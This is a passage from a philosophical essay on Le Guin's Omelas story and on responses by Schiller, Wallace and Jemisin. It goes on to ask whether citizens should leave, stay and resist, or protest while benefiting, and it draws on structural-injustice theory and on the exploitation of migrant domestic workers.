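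Schiller objects to readers who look for a way round the terms. He compares them to someone who solves the trolley problem by putting rockets on the trolley to jump it over the people on the tracks. He thinks Le Guin made the premise unfair on purpose, so that readers would have to ask whether their own happiness depends on somebody else's pain. In his view, imagining a clever reform lets readers feel noble without facing that question. He reads walking away as a metaphor that could cover any committed struggle against injustice, so he does not think Le Guin recommends giving up.

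His complaint is fair to Vivier's story, in which the narrator comforts the child and no harm follows. It is less fair to Kali Wallace, who argues in *The Ones Who Can't Walk Away* that Le Guin's story offers a false choice between staying and leaving, neither of which changes anything. The citizens never consult the child, and Wallace distrusts their reasons for keeping it locked up. She compares those reasons with the claim that giving money to the poor is pointless because they will waste it on drugs. She thinks people most need to question the belief that nothing can be done.

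Schiller and Wallace are partly talking about different people. Readers know that the terms are true because Le Guin made them true, and a reader who denies them has changed the story. Citizens know the terms only from their parents, so they can question them without evading anything, as long as they are prepared to find that the terms are real. If the terms are real, Wallace, who advises them to "find a better way," does not say what to do when there is none. The citizens would then have to decide whether to give up their happiness, which is Schiller's question.

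### Jemisin's city

Jemisin's *The Ones Who Stay and Fight* (2018) is about Um-Helat, a rich and peaceful city where nobody goes hungry and anyone without a home can have a flat. Its people differ in colour, faith and ability, and they believe everyone matters. Jemisin's narrator, like Le Guin's, suspects that the reader does not believe in the city and offers one more detail.

Some citizens have built devices that pick up broadcasts from our world, and have learned from them that some people consider others less important. Spreading this idea is illegal. Officials whom the narrator calls social workers have just killed a man for it, driving a pike through his spine and heart. His young daughter crouches beside the body and swears to make his killers die the same way. The social workers take this as a sign that he has passed the idea to her. One of them offers her a hand. If the girl takes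 it, they will quarantine her for several days and try to explain why her father had to die, and she will grow up to become a social worker. The narrator does not say what will happen if she refuses.

In *A True Utopia* (2018), an interview with The Paris Review, Jemisin says that many readers take Le Guin to mean that the only way to a better society is to walk away from this one. Jemisin doesn't think Le Guin is saying that, and she herself argues that "you've got to fix it, especially when there's nowhere to walk away to". Le Guin remarked that the revolutionary Odo was one of those who walked away, which also suggests that she was not recommending giving up.

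Jemisin says she could imagine a truly good society only by treating the idea that someone has to suffer as the flaw. She accepts that people suffer in Um-Helat, but says those people bring "the contagion of suffering to others". Schiller replies that this makes Um-Helat another Omelas, which depends on the suffering of rule-breakers instead of a child.

That comparison is hasty, because the city's harvests and music do not depend on anyone's pain, and its people would be glad if nobody ever broke this law. The narrator says the dead man knew and accepted the penalty, whereas the child in Omelas did nothing wrong and agreed to nothing. If the idea he spread were as deadly as a plague, stopping him might count as defending the city.

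But the story gives reason to doubt that the social workers had to kill him. They are contaminated by the same idea and go on living among the citizens, and they are ready to quarantine his daughter, so presumably they could have quarantined him too. The narrator also says lawbreakers "have to die as deterrence". The city therefore uses the man's death to frighten other people, much as the terror bomber uses the deaths of civilians. Jemisin's description of those who suffer also does not fit the daughter, who was only listening to her father. She has lost him, and the only future the narrator offers her is a lifetime of fighting for the people who killed him. Um-Helat therefore has at least one innocent victim, even if it does not depend on her unhappiness.

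Um-Helat would also be a harder place to protest in than Omelas. Hirschman writes that ordinary tyrannies silence complaints to the authorities, while the more frightful ones also stop people from talking to one another. Um-Helat kills people for passing on a thought. If reformers in Omelas rescued the child, some citizens would miss the old weather and suggest locking up another. The others should stop anyone who tried it, but they should let people argue for it and answer them. Free argument would probably have helped the reformers end the arrangement in the first place.

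Jemisin's narrator finally tells the reader, "So don't walk away. The child needs you, too, don't you see?" This is a good reason to stay and help the girl, but it does not require helping her the way the social workers do.

### The duty to resist

Young argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. Aragon and Jaggar (2018), in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*, think her view needs a further step, because being connected to an injustice does not by itself show that someone owes anything. The step they add is that people are "structurally complicit" when they act in ways that reinforce an unjust structure they belong to, whether or not they mean to. They think this complicity compromises people and gives them a responsibility to work with others for change, but does not make them blameworthy.

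Someone can be compromised without being to blame. Williams's lorry driver, for example, killed a child through no fault of his own, but he still has more reason than a bystander to do something for the child's family.

Aragon and Jaggar's main example is migrant domestic work. Some countries tie a worker's right to stay to a single employer, and some do not let her leave without that employer's permission. They consider two ways a decent person might respond. She could pay her own cleaner well and give her flexible hours, but this would leave every other cleaner just as vulnerable. Or she could refuse to hire anyone, but she may already have helped sustain the industry, and in a rich country she may keep benefiting from it whatever she does. They conclude that she can meet her responsibility only by trying to change the industry, for example by supporting the workers' unions, pressing for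 visa reform, or talking to other employers about pay and conditions.

The habits that keep most citizens of Omelas quiet fit their description of structural injustice well, though much else that happens there does not, because somebody locks the door on purpose. Parents explain the terms to their children, friends reassure one another that the child could never enjoy freedom, and few of them think they are doing anything to the child by saying so. Someone who stopped repeating these excuses, and said why, would already be resisting.

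The argument against keeping one's hands clean also applies to those who leave, since they reinforced the arrangement while they lived by it. But it does not show that people must stay to resist. A citizen who moved to the next town and spent her life persuading travellers to boycott the festival might do more for the child than one who stayed and held meetings that nobody attended.

### Benefiting while protesting

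A citizen who stays to protest keeps her good health and fine weather. If her campaign fails for fifty years, she will have had a whole happy life that depended on the child's suffering, while being able to think of herself as the child's friend. Those who left might fairly question how much she gave up.

The protester could answer that she is not staying for the good weather, and that giving it up would not help the child. Barry and Wiens likewise do not require the men at the law firm that discriminates to resign if they work for reform instead. But the protester has a reason to distrust her own judgment. She will lose 30 points if she succeeds, so she may overestimate how well slow methods work.

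So we need to distinguish her from a citizen who only means to act someday. Firenze hopes that the people of Omelas will eventually free the child together, but anyone can share that hope without acting on it. A serious protester will have done things that make sense only if she expects the arrangement to end, such as storing grain or telling her family what is coming. She will probably have lost some friends. She would also be glad to hear that somebody had opened the cellar and no famine had followed, even if her campaign had played no part.

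She should also decide in advance how long to go on, because otherwise her protest could become another way of living with the terms. If the campaign has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding each year, it has about a 35 per cent chance of failing for ten years in a row, by which time the child would be almost twenty, if it were still alive. If she expects that freeing the child would only turn Omelas into an ordinary town, she should set an early date to stop persuading people and open the door, though she may have good reason to set a later one if she expects a famine.

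### Omelas and real societies

In real societies, people's comforts rarely depend on anyone's misery in the way Le Guin's terms require. A family's floors would be just as clean if the cleaner could change employers. Some employers do gain from mistreating workers, and Aragon and Jaggar cite an International Domestic Workers Federation estimate that those who exploit or underpay domestic workers make $8 billion a year in illegal profits. But if they had to pay fair wages, they would lose only money they should never have kept. This makes the case for protest much stronger than in Omelas, because reform does not require anyone to give up a paradise. Jemisin goes further, saying the world has always had enough for everyone. Even if she is too optimistic, people who claim that a particular cruelty is necessary should have to show that it is.

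There are also many more victims in the real world than in Omelas. The International Labour Organization estimated that more than 67 million people did domestic work in 2013, almost one in six of them outside their own country. No single act could free them all, so each bystander has an easier excuse for doing nothing than someone who visits the child in Omelas. But protesters can make partial progress. Helping a thousand workers is worthwhile even if millions are left, whereas the child's conditions in Omelas can't be improved even slightly. The workers can also speak for themselves through the unions and international federation they have set up. They may want better pay and the right to change jobs more than they want the industry to disappear. Protesters who decided for them would be treating them rather like the child, whom nobody consults.

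The citizens of Omelas can visit the cellar, but much real abuse happens in private homes, and even the number of domestic workers is highly uncertain. People also disagree about what causes the harm and whether a reform might make things worse. Protesters should therefore put some effort into finding out, and be ready to change their demands. Uncertainty does not justify doing nothing, though, because those who say change is impossible may be just as mistaken. Pfaff (2006) observes in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that many specialists failed to see how unstable the East German regime was until it fell. Until the mid-1980s, the International Labour Organization's conventions explicitly excluded domestic workers from most of their protections, but in 2011 it adopted a convention specifically for them.

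Finally, real people cannot stop benefiting from injustice altogether by moving, though moving may still be worthwhile because some places are much less unjust than others. Jemisin says that wherever we go in the present world, capitalism will exploit us either completely or somewhat. The complaint that protesters go on benefiting has less force here than in Omelas, because they would also go on benefiting if they left. They can still be asked to give up what they can. For example, an employer who campaigns for domestic workers' rights should begin by letting her own cleaner join a union.
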